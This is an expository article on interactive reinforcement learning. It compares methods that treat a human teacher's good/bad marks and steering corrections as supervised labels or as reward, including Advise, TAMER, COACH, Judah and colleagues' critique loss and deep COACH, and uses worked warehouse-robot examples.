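# Critiques of single actions as supervised labels in interactive reinforcement learning

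## What a teacher's mark on an action can mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a human teacher who watches the agent and comments while it learns. The comment can be as simple as pressing a "good" or "bad" button after a single action. A critique is a mark of this kind, with no reward value attached.

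Researchers use critiques in two main ways. Some use them as labels for supervised learning, treating each mark as the correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010) combined this with ordinary practice for reward. Others convert each mark into a number and give it to the agent as reward. The choice between the two depends on what the teacher means by a mark, which is unclear when the mark is only "bad".

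### States, policies and values

Suppose a warehouse robot carrying a parcel arrives at a junction, where it can go left, straight or right, or stop. The junction is a state and the four options are actions. The robot's policy is the rule that gives each action its probability in that state: 0.50 for left, 0.30 for straight, 0.15 for right and 0.05 for stop. Straight and right are equally good routes to the packing table. Left gets there by a detour, and stop ends the run with the parcel undelivered.

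A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action, here perhaps a bonus for delivery minus a small penalty for every second. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones. Two expected returns matter most, and *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines both in the standard way. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return if the agent starts in that state and follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in that state and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state.

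Suppose straight and right each have an action value of 10, left has 4 and stop has 0. The value of the junction is then 0.50 × 4 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 6.5, so left has an advantage of −2.5 and straight has one of +3.5. A robot that knew these numbers would need no teacher, but a reinforcement learner has to try both left and stop often enough to estimate them.

In supervised learning, each example has a label, which is the correct answer, and the learner adjusts until its own answers match the labels. A critique or correction is an action label when it serves as a training target for the policy. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of a policy from states and actions recorded while an expert acts. At each recorded state it raises the probability of the expert's action, usually by minimising −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state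 s.

### From a mark to a demonstration

Teachers can convey more than "good" and "bad". Training on such signals while the learner acts is usually called *interactive imitation learning*. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, separates feedback on how well the agent did from feedback on how to do better. Najar and Chetouani place the signals on what they call an exploration-control spectrum, where the agent needs to explore less and the teacher has more control as signals specify the right policy more directly.

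The good/bad mark leaves the robot the most to explore. If the teacher marks "left" as bad, that rules out one of four exits, and the robot must still try the others. But the mark requires little of the teacher. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a simulated helicopter, where a person who can't fly well enough to demonstrate may still be able to judge the flight.

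In a relative correction, the teacher gives a direction, such as "slower" or "further to the right". The action has to vary by degree, so this kind of feedback suits the robot's speed better than its choice of exit. In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) write the correction as a direction h of length one and derive from it the action a + e·h, where a is what the robot did and e is a small step that the designer picks. If the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, the teacher signals "slower" and e is 0.2, the derived speed is 1.3 metres per second. The signal doesn't imply that 1.3 is the best speed. The teacher has to know which way performance improves but not exactly how to act, which *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals* (2024) counts as an advantage of relative corrections.

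In an absolute correction, the teacher states or performs the action the robot should have taken, such as "go straight". Behaviour cloning can use this label at once, but it may treat the named action as the only good one. The loss here is −log 0.30, about 1.2, and it reaches zero only when straight has probability 1, so training pushes the probability of right towards zero even though right is just as good. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses a weaker definition, in which a correction is a change that makes a stretch of behaviour better than it was. Under that definition, the correction implies that straight is better than left but implies nothing about right.

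A full demonstration is a whole sequence of states and actions with the teacher in control. It gives the learner the most information and requires the most effort from the teacher, but it covers only the states the teacher visits. A teacher who always drives straight on never shows the robot how to recover from the left-hand detour. The DAgger family of methods addresses this by asking an expert to label the states the learner itself reaches.

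As a compromise, much current robot training uses interventions, in which a human teacher takes control for a while and then hands it back. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) describes the resulting data, in which every time step has a robot action but only the steps where the human has stepped in also have a human action. Its policy predicts a chunk of several consecutive actions, and a chunk has a complete label only if the human was in control at every step. A takeover shorter than a chunk therefore yields no complete label.

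The familiar feedback for language models compares two whole outputs, so it concerns stretches of behaviour rather than single actions. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) regard such comparisons as one very limited form of feedback among many.

### Four readings of "left is bad"

Back at the junction, the robot goes left and the teacher marks the action as bad.

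One reading is "left is not optimal". The mark is then a label on the policy, and methods that treat critiques as a classification problem read it this way. So does Advise, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced in 2013. They allow for mistakes through the consistency C, the probability that a mark agrees with the optimal policy, and for silence through the feedback likelihood L, the probability that the teacher marks an action at all. Let Δ be the number of "right" marks on an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is optimal, judged on its own marks, is

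C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8 and a single "wrong", Δ is −1 and the formula gives 0.2. Advise also assumes that each state has only one optimal action. Under this assumption, one "wrong" reduces left's weight to (1 − C)/C, or a quarter, of any unmarked action's weight. Advise multiplies these weights into the policy the robot has learned from reward. The junction violates the assumption because it has two best exits. Griffith and colleagues had the same problem in their test games and removed it by adding a small penalty to the extra optimal actions.

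The mark can also mean "move away from left", an instruction to change the action without specifying the best one. Methods built on corrections use this interpretation. Li and colleagues turn each correction into a set of actions consistent with it and train the policy to put its probability within that set. They designed this method for corrections, which contain more information than a mark alone. Applied to the mark at the junction, it would produce a set containing straight, right and stop. Training would raise the probability of stopping along with that of the two good exits, and only further feedback could shrink the set.

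Reward-based methods treat a teacher's mark as a numerical reward for the action, such as minus one for going left, but they differ in how they use the number. The TAMER framework of Knox and Stone combines this numerical signal with supervised learning. The agent learns to predict the teacher's reinforcement for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future reinforcement, because the teacher has presumably already considered the long-term effects. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) therefore treats TAMER as equivalent to learning the optimal action value directly from the marks.

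Other systems add the number to the task's own reward and maximise the return, so the mark also affects earlier decisions. While the robot still goes left half the time, the minus one lowers the value of the junction by 0.5 and makes the corridor leading there look worse too. Positive marks can create loops. If a teacher gives plus one whenever the robot approaches the packing table and nothing when it backs off, the robot can collect unlimited reward by moving back and forth. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite earlier findings that such reward cycles often appear when a learner treats human feedback as reward. The designer must also choose the size of the number. When Griffith and colleagues compared reward shaping with Advise, they tried conversions from 1 to 1,000 and found that 100 worked best in a small Pac-Man game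 and 1 in a small Frogger.

Finally, the teacher may mean "left is worse than what you usually do". This is the advantage, and MacGlashan and colleagues interpret marks this way in their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). (An unrelated method for relative corrections, called "corrective COACH" in this report, has the same acronym.) Their algorithm changes the policy in proportion to the mark, making the marked action more likely if the mark is positive and less likely if it is negative. With the values above, left has an advantage of −2.5, so the teacher should mark it as bad. For a robot that stops at the junction nine times in ten and otherwise goes left, the junction has a value of 0.4 and left has an advantage of +3.6, so the teacher should mark the same action as good.

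A teacher's mark can depend on how the learner behaved earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. For two episodes the dog followed a fixed script that was bad, passable or good, and in the third it always took the passable route, which was safe but roundabout. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response to the first step of the third episode was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good. The step was the same in every case, which contradicts the assumption in TAMER and Advise that a mark is a fixed property of state and action. The marks match the advantage only loosely, because a step that repeats passable behaviour has an advantage near zero, yet participants punished it at least as hard as the same step from a dog that had got worse.

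The same mark leads to different policies depending on how it is read. The calculation below assumes a consistency of 0.8 for Advise and a learning rate of 1 for COACH. The fifth and last rows also assume a softmax policy, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

| Reading of "left is bad" | Left | Straight | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mark | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
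| Not optimal (Advise) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Move away (all probability into the remaining set) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Earns −1 (TAMER, ties broken at random) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Earns −1 (added to the robot's own action scores) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Worse than usual (one step of actor-critic COACH) | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Every method lowers left, but none can determine from this mark that right is as good as straight. TAMER makes right and straight equal, but only by raising stop to the same level. The COACH step widens the gap between right and straight because a softmax update favours actions that were already likely.

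All of this assumes that the mark refers to the action the robot has just taken. Human feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and the physical robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a mark could arrive 6 to 24 actions after the one it was meant for. Najar and Chetouani report that teachers who can only say "good" or "bad" also use those words to hint at what the agent should do next. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, note that in tests with synthetic feedback, whether these algorithms converged depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind they were designed for. They add that instructions to the teacher can change which kind of feedback the teacher gives, so a designer has some control over what the marks will mean.

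### Labels or reward

Training on marks as labels has advantages over learning from reward, because one "bad" can spare the robot dozens of detours and nobody has to program a reward function. But a label doesn't show how bad an action was. A turn that wastes ten seconds and a turn that wrecks a shelf both get "bad", while a well-designed reward distinguishes them. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the value of collecting expert corrections depends on whether they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. It also describes reward as potentially useful where expert actions are expensive and outcomes are easy to verify, as with parcel delivery.

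Real marks often don't meet those conditions. They may be few. If the teacher marks only left, the robot has to interpret the lack of a mark on right. Marks may also be wrong, and a learner that treats every label as certain will rule out a good exit because of one mistaken mark. Or they may be bunched, with a hundred at this junction and none at the loading dock where the robot keeps getting stuck.

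A learner trained by behaviour cloning seems unlikely to surpass its teacher, since its target is the teacher's own action. Critiques limit the learner less. In an experiment described by Zhang and colleagues, human trainers performed the task themselves, and the agent they had trained using Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, outperformed them.

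## Marks of good and bad treated as a classification problem

Judah and colleagues designed their 2010 system for teachers who know the task but not how the agent works internally. The system alternates between two stages. In the critique stage, the teacher scrolls back and forth through a recording of the agent's current behaviour and can mark any available action in any state as good or bad. In the practice stage, the agent acts alone, collects reward and computes a new policy from the reward and all the marks so far.

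The teacher may also mark actions that the agent never took. When the warehouse robot turns left at the junction, the teacher can mark "left" as bad and, in the same state, "straight" as good. The other two actions, right and stop, stay unmarked. Najar and Chetouani list the method under evaluative feedback, which suits the mark on "left", but the mark on "straight" is closer to an absolute correction. Each marked state has a set of good actions and a set of bad ones, either of which may be empty.

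In *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009) describe their 2007 method, which combined demonstrations with a human teacher's critiques of the learner's behaviour. They report that the learner became more successful and efficient than its teacher. Unlike Judah and colleagues, they did not include a practice stage or test the method with outside users.

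### Any one of several actions will do

A teacher with unlimited patience would list, for each state s, the set O(s) of all actions that are equally good and better than every other action. At the junction, these would be going straight and turning right. O(s) records the teacher's opinion, so it can differ from the truly optimal actions and can vary between teachers or from day to day.

Judah and colleagues call learning from such lists *any-label learning*. The learner should have a high probability of choosing something on the list, and it doesn't matter what. Formally, the goal is to maximise the product, over all labelled states, of

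π(O(s)|s) = the sum of π(a|s) over the actions a in O(s).

The robot goes straight with probability 0.30 and right with probability 0.15, so it scores 0.45 at the junction. It would score 1 if it always went straight, always went right, or chose between the two by tossing a coin.

Two better-known problems use training data of the same form. In multi-label learning, the learner must output every label in the set and no others, as when a program tags a photograph with everything in it. In partial-label learning, only one label in the set is correct, and the learner does not know which. In an example from *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues, 2023), a multi-label learner must find all the safe paths between two places, while an any-label learner needs only one.

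Learning to predict one correct label can be possible even when learning to predict the whole set of correct labels is not. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the correct labels for each input are either 1 and 2 or 1 and 3, with no pattern from one input to the next. No fixed number of examples is enough for a learner to predict the whole set on new inputs, but a learner that needs only one correct label can answer 1 every time, without any training.

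Even with complete lists, any-label training favors the allowed label that is already most likely. With straight and right both on the list, the first training step at the junction raises the score of straight by 0.37 and that of right by 0.18 (at a learning rate of 1), so straight, which was already more likely, extends its lead. Zombori and colleagues proved that in a simple softmax classifier trained on one example, all the probability eventually goes to whichever allowed label was most likely at the start. This is harmless for one junction, since the robot only needs one good exit.

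Training on lists of allowed labels can miss the correct label when the lists for a state differ. Zombori and colleagues trained a network on one input with two lists, {A, B} and {A, C}, after giving B and C an initial advantage. Only A satisfies both lists. Training missed A in 6 of 30 trials with ten possible labels, and in all ten trials with a hundred labels. Their alternative loss, which keeps the ratios between allowed labels steady, found A reliably. Since a teacher's list can change from day to day, a critique system could have the same problem.

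### From incomplete marks to a loss

Real teachers typically mark the agent's action as bad and perhaps one alternative as good, without listing every good action. Judah and colleagues warn that treating the marked good actions as the whole of O(s) makes learning harder than necessary, because the learner then has to find some feature that separates going straight from turning right when no important feature does. This method also fails if the teacher marks nothing as good.

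Their solution is a *user model*, a set of assumptions about how marks relate to the unseen list. It gives each action a probability q(a) of being on the list:

- 1 − ε⁺ if the teacher marked the action as good, where ε⁺ is the rate of mistaken "good" marks;
- ε⁻ if the teacher marked it as bad, where ε⁻ is the rate of mistaken "bad" marks;
- δ if the teacher left it unmarked.

The designer chooses all three numbers. A high δ suits a task in which many actions are usually fine, and high noise rates suit a careless teacher. (Advise, by comparison, has a single consistency C for both kinds of mark.)

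The marks now define a probability for every possible list, and training can maximise the average any-label score over those lists. For each marked state, the loss is

−log E[π(O(s)|s)],

where E is the average over possible lists. Adding these terms up over all marked states gives the total loss.

Computing the average directly would mean going through every subset of the actions: 16 for the junction and 1,024 for a choice of ten actions. Judah and colleagues' Theorem 1 removes the need. Write Q(O) for the probability of a list O. The average is

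Σ over lists O of Q(O) × Σ over actions a in O of π(a|s).

Both sums are finite, so their order can change:

Σ over actions a of π(a|s) × Σ over lists O containing a of Q(O).

The second sum is the total probability of all lists that contain a, which is q(a), so the average is Σ π(a|s) q(a). The user model treats the actions as independent of one another, but the result doesn't require this because it depends only on each action's probability of being on the list.

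Let P(good) be the policy's total probability on the actions marked good, and P(bad) its total on those marked bad. The unmarked actions share the remaining 1 − P(good) − P(bad), so the average equals

(1 − ε⁺) P(good) + ε⁻ P(bad) + δ (1 − P(good) − P(bad)).

Collecting terms gives the closed form of the theorem:

loss for one state = −log[δ + (1 − ε⁺ − δ) P(good) + (ε⁻ − δ) P(bad)].

For their experiments Judah and colleagues assumed that teachers make no mistakes and that an unmarked action has an even chance of being good, so ε⁺ = ε⁻ = 0 and δ = 0.5. The expression in brackets becomes half of 1 + P(good) − P(bad), and the total loss is

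−Σ log(1 + P(good) − P(bad)) + a constant.

The paper omits the minus sign from this simplified formula. That must be a mistake, because the general theorem has the sign and minimising the printed version would make the good actions less likely.

### What the loss does at the junction

Suppose "left" is marked bad and "straight" good, and the robot's policy chooses them with probabilities 0.50 and 0.30. The average any-label score is then (1 + 0.30 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.40, and the loss is −log 0.40, or about 0.92.

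To see which way training moves the policy, suppose that the robot has a separate score for each exit and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If g is the average any-label score, the gradient of the loss on the score of action a is

π(a|s) × (1 − q(a)/g).

Training moves each score opposite to its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the score. Plain imitation of "straight" uses the same formula, with q = 1 for straight, q = 0 for the other three, and g = 0.30. The table compares the two at a learning rate of 1.

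| | Left | Straight | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Gradient, imitation of "straight" | +0.50 | −0.70 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Gradient, critique loss | +0.50 | −0.45 | −0.0375 | −0.0125 |
| Policy after one step of imitation | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Policy after one step of the critique loss | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Imitation lowers *right* at once. The critique loss raises it slightly, because *right* has an even chance of being on the list, which is better than the policy's current average of 0.40. It raises *stop* for the same reason.

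The critique loss raises the probability of right only briefly. Once straight is more likely than left, the average score passes 0.5 and the gradient on every unmarked action changes sign. Here that happens after one step, so the probability of right rises from 0.15 to 0.159, then drops to 0.140 on the second step and keeps falling. At the optimum, all the probability is on straight and the average score is 1. An even split between straight and right would be just as good for the parcel but would average only 0.75. The critique loss therefore delays the narrowing that imitation causes but doesn't prevent it. The teacher would have to mark right as good too to keep its probability from falling to zero.

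The bias δ controls how fast this happens. At δ = 0, with no noise, the loss is −log P(good). With one good mark, this is ordinary behaviour cloning, and the mark on "left" adds nothing. A "bad" mark on its own would have no usable loss, since the average is zero whatever the policy does. At δ = 1, the loss is −log(1 − P(bad)), so the "good" mark has no effect and any policy that avoids "left" is optimal, including one that always stops. Judah and colleagues use δ = 0.5, halfway between these extremes, and later methods treat unmarked actions in other ways.

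Recent theory supports the warning against treating the marked actions as a complete list of good actions. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with many correct answers, where the learner sees only one correct answer to each training question. Maximising the likelihood of those answers works if a small family of models can describe how the demonstrator picks among the correct ones. If only the rule for what counts as correct is simple, this method can fail even in simple situations. The paper gives a different learner that succeeds in that case, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules.

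Hanneke and colleagues compare such demonstrations with right-or-wrong answers about a label that the learner proposes, which is close to a critique of a single action. Suppose there are two kinds of task. In the first, label 1 is always correct, and so is either 2 or 3, depending unpredictably on the input. In the second, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. The learner can find out which kind it faces by asking once whether 1 is correct, and can then always be right by giving the same label for every input. But if the demonstrator happens never to show label 1, the learner cannot tell which kind it faces, and no number of demonstrations is enough. Even where demonstrations suffice, halving the error when each input has two correct labels can require about four times as many demonstrations in the worst case, but only about twice as many right-or-wrong answers.

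This is a good argument for collecting marks even from teachers who can demonstrate, but it applies only loosely to a person watching a robot. In these examples, the answers are never wrong and the inputs are drawn independently. People make mistakes, and each state on a robot's route depends on the one before.

### The same marks as immediate reward

Suppose the designer gave the robot a reward of +1 for a good action, −1 for a bad one and 0 for an unmarked one, and the robot maximized only its next reward. Its expected reward would be P(good) − P(bad), and the simplified critique loss uses the logarithm of 1 + P(good) − P(bad). In any single state, treating the marks as labels and treating them as immediate rewards therefore push the policy in the same direction, but with different strength.

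Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, analyse the version without a logarithm. They train language models on mathematics problems, with +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. In their formulas, rewarding a choice raises its score and lowers the score of every alternative, including any that would have been correct. Penalising a choice lowers its score and raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were, as in the actor-critic COACH step at the junction.

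Their experiments fit this analysis. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, one only by penalizing its incorrect solutions and the other only by rewarding its correct ones. On a standard set of test problems, first-try accuracy rose from 63.2% to 75.7% with penalties and to 74.1% with rewards. With 256 tries per problem, the penalized model still solved 96.9% of the problems at least once, the same as before training, while the rewarded model fell to 91.2%. An automatic checker graded whole solutions, so the results are only weak evidence about human teachers. But they suggest that "bad" marks are worth collecting even when the teacher names no alternative, provided the learner already gives the good alternatives a fair probability.

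The logarithm matters most when the policy gives a wrong action a high probability. If the robot goes left with probability 0.99, the penalty without a logarithm lowers left's score by 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Zhu and colleagues consider such small updates a benefit because they preserve behaviour that a model learned earlier. Under Judah and colleagues' noise-free loss, a single "bad" mark lowers the score by 0.99, about a hundred times as much. The larger update is better for a teacher who has just seen the robot repeat a mistake, as long as the mark is right. Setting ε⁻ to 0.1 instead of zero shrinks the reduction to about 0.04, because a mark that contradicts a confident policy is then more likely to be a mistake. The experiments used zero, so one mistaken mark could have a strong effect.

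### Weighing practice against critique

A loss on critiques takes no account of reward. To bring in practice, Judah and colleagues choose the policy that maximises

λ × estimated reward − (1 − λ) × critique loss,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the agent learns only from the labels, and at λ = 1 it learns only from reward.

The estimated reward is the total reward that a candidate policy would earn in one episode. The agent computes it from episodes it has already played, usually under older policies. It weights each episode by the probability that the candidate policy would have made the same choices, divided by the probability under the policy that made them. For example, if the old policy gave the two decisions in an episode probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the candidate gives them 0.8 and 0.5, the weight is 0.40/0.20 = 2. The unknown behaviour of the environment cancels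 out of the ratio.

The estimate is biased because Judah and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights, though they call it unbiased. The bias fades only as episodes accumulate, and each practice stage added just ten. To make the episodes more varied, the agent followed its current policy with probability 0.8 and otherwise followed a more random version of it.

λ is hard to choose. Setting it to 0.5 doesn't give the two parts equal influence, since one is measured in reward points and the other in sums of logarithms. An earlier method by Rosenstein and Barto changed the balance between reward and supervision on a fixed schedule. Judah and colleagues found schedules hard to set, because the best weight varied widely with the user, the task and the quality of the marks.

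The agent chooses λ by trial. In each practice stage, it computes the best policy for each of 11 evenly spaced values of λ from 0 to 1. It then runs each policy several times and keeps the one that earns the most reward. This is feasible because the agent can fit all 11 policies to the same stored episodes and marks.

This procedure chooses the final policy by reward. If the marks are poor, the agent can keep the policy for λ = 1, which ignores them. This protects the agent from a bad teacher, but one unlucky round of test runs may also lead it to override a good teacher's carefully placed marks.

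### Four teachers in simulation

The test task was a small battle in Wargus, a real-time strategy game. The agent controlled five soldiers against five run by the game's own program. Every 20 game cycles, the agent chose a target for each of its soldiers in turn from ten options, which included soldiers on its own side. All five soldiers shared one policy, which scored each option using 27 hand-written features, such as the target's health. The reward rose with damage inflicted and fell with damage received, with bonuses for kills and penalties for losses.

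Judah and colleagues picked this task because the other ways of teaching suit it poorly. The action is too fast for a person to press "good" or "bad" in real time, as TAMER requires, whereas a teacher watching a recording can stop and think. Teaching by demonstration is also impractical because most people would find it too hard to control five soldiers at once.

A controlled comparison replayed marks that people had made during the user study to the learner. For each of two maps, the marks came from the best and the worst of the teachers who had trained the combined system. The learner received a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a teacher's marks and then practised for up to 100 episodes. Scores are the winning side's remaining hit points, negative if the agent lost, averaged over five runs.

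| Teacher | Map | Marks | All marks, no practice | All marks, 100 episodes | A quarter of the marks, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 3 | 1 | 115 | −96.0 | 92.6 | −49.0 |
| User 4 | 1 | 33 | 160.0 | 161.2 | −34.8 |
| No teacher | 1 | 0 | −230.9 | −79.2 | n/a |
| User 1 | 2 | 36 | 21.0 | 87.6 | −5.7 |
| User 2 | 2 | 91 | 64.0 | 118.8 | −83.0 |
| No teacher | 2 | 0 | −210.9 | −33.7 | n/a |

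The full sets of marks could replace a great deal of practice. With reward alone, and 500 episodes of practice instead of 100, the learner scored −7.4 on the first map and 12.1, a narrow win, on the second. For three of the four teachers, learning from the marks without any practice produced higher scores on both maps.

The number of marks was a poor guide to their value. User 4's 33 marks produced a score of 160, and practice could add almost nothing to it. User 3's 115 marks on the same map produced a losing policy, though practice then made it win clearly. Using three quarters of User 3's marks instead of half lowered the score without practice from −86 to −130, but after 100 episodes of practice the larger set scored 76.8 and the smaller set −9.0. Judah and colleagues suggest that the added marks contained mistakes, which practice later outweighed.

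User 2's results are an exception to the rule that more marks help, although the paper describes User 3 as the only one. With a quarter of User 2's marks, the learner finished at −83.0, well below the −33.7 it reached on that map with no marks, so a small batch of advice can be worse than none. Testing 11 values of λ should have prevented this, since one of them switches the marks off. It evidently didn't, perhaps because a few test runs rank policies unreliably, or because the marks had already steered practice towards less useful episodes.

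Each score is for the best policy found so far, which favours practice because more episodes give more chances to find a good one. Judah and colleagues say their conclusions also hold for the policy the agent actually had after each episode.

### Ten teachers in person

The user study had ten participants, four of them without a background in computer science. Each participant taught two systems, one on each map. The first learned from labels only, and the second was the combined system, which practiced for three to seven minutes at a time between critiques. Participants had 30 minutes for the first and 60 for the second, so that they could give both about the same amount of advice despite waiting through the practice.

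All ten participants taught the labels-only system to score at least 0, a draw, and nine did so with the combined system. Learning from reward alone had taken 500 episodes to do about as well, which was far more time than the participants had.

Surprisingly, adding practice to the labels didn't help. Nine of the ten participants reached a score of 50 with labels only, and the paper gives a total of six of ten for the combined system. That total looks wrong, because the same table lists two of four participants on the first map and six of six on the second, which makes eight, and the paper's text matches these separate figures. With eight, the gap is one participant instead of three. Six participants reached a score of 80 with labels only, and four did with the combined system. The text also reports an advantage for labels only at a score of 100, but the table lists two participants for each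 system.

So the study gives only weak evidence that the labels-only system was better, and somewhat stronger evidence that the combined system did not show the benefit predicted from the simulations. Judah and colleagues offer several reasons, based on questionnaires and watching the participants. Waiting for practice to finish was tedious. With labels only, people saw the effect of their marks almost at once, and most of them gave that system nearly twice as many marks in half the time. Some practice stages also returned poor policies that seemed to ignore earlier advice, which frustrated participants and may have made their later marks worse.

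The first two reasons would explain why the study and the simulations disagree. The simulations varied only the amount of practice and held the marks fixed, but in the study, more practice also meant fewer marks. Judah and colleagues add that a few minutes of practice were too short to make up for the smaller number of marks. Outside a laboratory, the teacher could leave the agent to practise and check on it now and then. The teacher would avoid the waiting, but could still return to find that the agent no longer followed some of the advice.

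## Corrections treated as targets, directions or sets of actions

In the battle game of Judah and colleagues, each soldier had ten options, so a teacher could mark one without marking the other nine. A steering command can take any value in a range. A teacher who sees the warehouse robot take a bend too wide can easily say "more", but can rarely say that the right command was 0.5. Methods for learning from this signal differ in how much they infer from it. Some convert "more" into a target number, and one recent method converts it into a range of acceptable commands.

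The examples below all use the same bend. Steering commands run from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the best command for this bend is 0.5.

### Corrective COACH

Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar proposed corrective COACH in 2015 for teachers without expert knowledge of the task. After the robot acts, the teacher may send a signal for each dimension of the action: +1 for "more", −1 for "less" and 0 for no comment. The algorithm then moves the action in that direction by a fixed step, the error size e. With e = 0.2, "more" changes a command of 0 to 0.2.

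Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, lay out the calculation. The policy is a weighted sum of features, π(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state and θ holds the weights. A second weighted sum, H(s) = ψ·φ(s), predicts the teacher's signal in that state. Whenever h is not zero, the algorithm takes three steps:

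1. It moves the prediction towards the signal: ψ ← ψ + β(h − H(s))φ(s), where β is a fixed learning rate.
2. It sets the policy's learning rate from the size of the prediction: α = |H(s)| + c, where c is a small constant.
3. It updates the policy: θ ← θ + α·h·e·φ(s).

The second step adjusts the size of the change to the teacher's signals. If the teacher keeps saying "more", the prediction approaches 1 and the policy moves in large steps. If the signals alternate, which probably means the policy is close to the right value, the prediction stays near zero and the steps shrink, but the constant c keeps them above zero. The third step is ordinary supervised learning, a gradient step on the squared error between the action taken and that action plus h × e.

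In an example with β = 0.5, c = 0.1, e = 0.2 and a single feature that always equals 1, three "more" signals raise the robot's command from 0 to 0.12, 0.29 and then 0.49. A fourth overshoots to 0.69. When the teacher then says "less", the prediction drops from 0.94 to about −0.03, so the command falls by only 0.03. The next "less" lowers it by 0.12, to 0.54. The rule makes fine adjustment possible, but the first signal in a new direction has little effect.

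### Storing the corrected action as a label

Corrective COACH uses each correction for one policy update and keeps no record of it beyond its trace in the weights. That is wasteful for a neural network, which usually needs many passes over its data. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, therefore gave their version, deep COACH, a memory. After a correction it computes the label

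y = action taken + h × e,

trains the policy on it at once, and stores it together with the state. It also trains on a random batch of stored labels after every correction and at every tenth time step, whether or not the teacher has commented.

*Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019) explains that the memory replaces the teacher model H because both use past corrections to modify the effect of new ones.

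Replaying labels helped a great deal. The 2018 experiments included balancing a pole on a cart and driving a simulated racing car, with a trained policy in place of a human teacher. The learner did better with replay and 20% wrong corrections than with perfect corrections and no replay. In the racing game, an experienced human teacher also used deep COACH to train a policy for about 75 minutes. That policy averaged 903 over repeated evaluations, and the game counts as solved at 900. The best reinforcement learner in the comparison scored 906, but deep COACH used the reward only to measure progress.

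The 2019 version learned to process camera images during the teaching, while the earlier version needed a separate session of recorded demonstrations. For ten human teachers, this cut the time needed by about 45% in the racing game and by more than 80% in a simulated road-following task. An experienced teacher then took six minutes to train a small real robot to follow the road.

### Why these labels age

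The memories in the 2018 experiments held only 200 labels for the pole and 1,000 for the car, and dropped the oldest labels first. They had to be short because a label made from a relative correction depends on what the policy did at the time.

In the DAgger family, an expert supplies the best action for a state, and that label stays correct however the learner changes. A deep COACH label only improves on the action the policy took at the time, so it can become wrong as the policy learns. Suppose the robot steers at 0 in the bend, the teacher says "more", and the stored target is 0.2. That target helps while the policy still steers at 0. Once the policy has reached 0.4, replaying the target pulls it back towards 0.2 and away from the best command of 0.5, even though the teacher made no mistake.

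The problem persists with several corrections. Suppose the teacher signals "more" at 0, "more" at 0.2 and, after the robot has overshot, "less" at 0.7. All three signals are right and produce the targets 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. A network that minimizes squared error, with equal weight on each target, outputs their average, 0.37.

A shorter memory discards old targets before they do much harm. But López Bosque (2021) points out in *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments* that it also encourages catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained mainly on recent situations loses what it learned about earlier ones. A long or varied task needs more labels than a short memory can hold.

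López Bosque measured the effect on three simulated robot-arm tasks: sliding a puck into a goal, opening a drawer and pressing a button. Deep COACH did worst with the smallest error size, 0.01, most clearly in the puck task. Small steps need more corrections to cover the same distance, and each correction leaves another outdated target behind. Memory length mattered less than one would expect from this explanation. In the puck task, shorter memories gave slightly better final results than longer ones, but in the button task the length made no visible difference.

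### Replacing or recalculating the label

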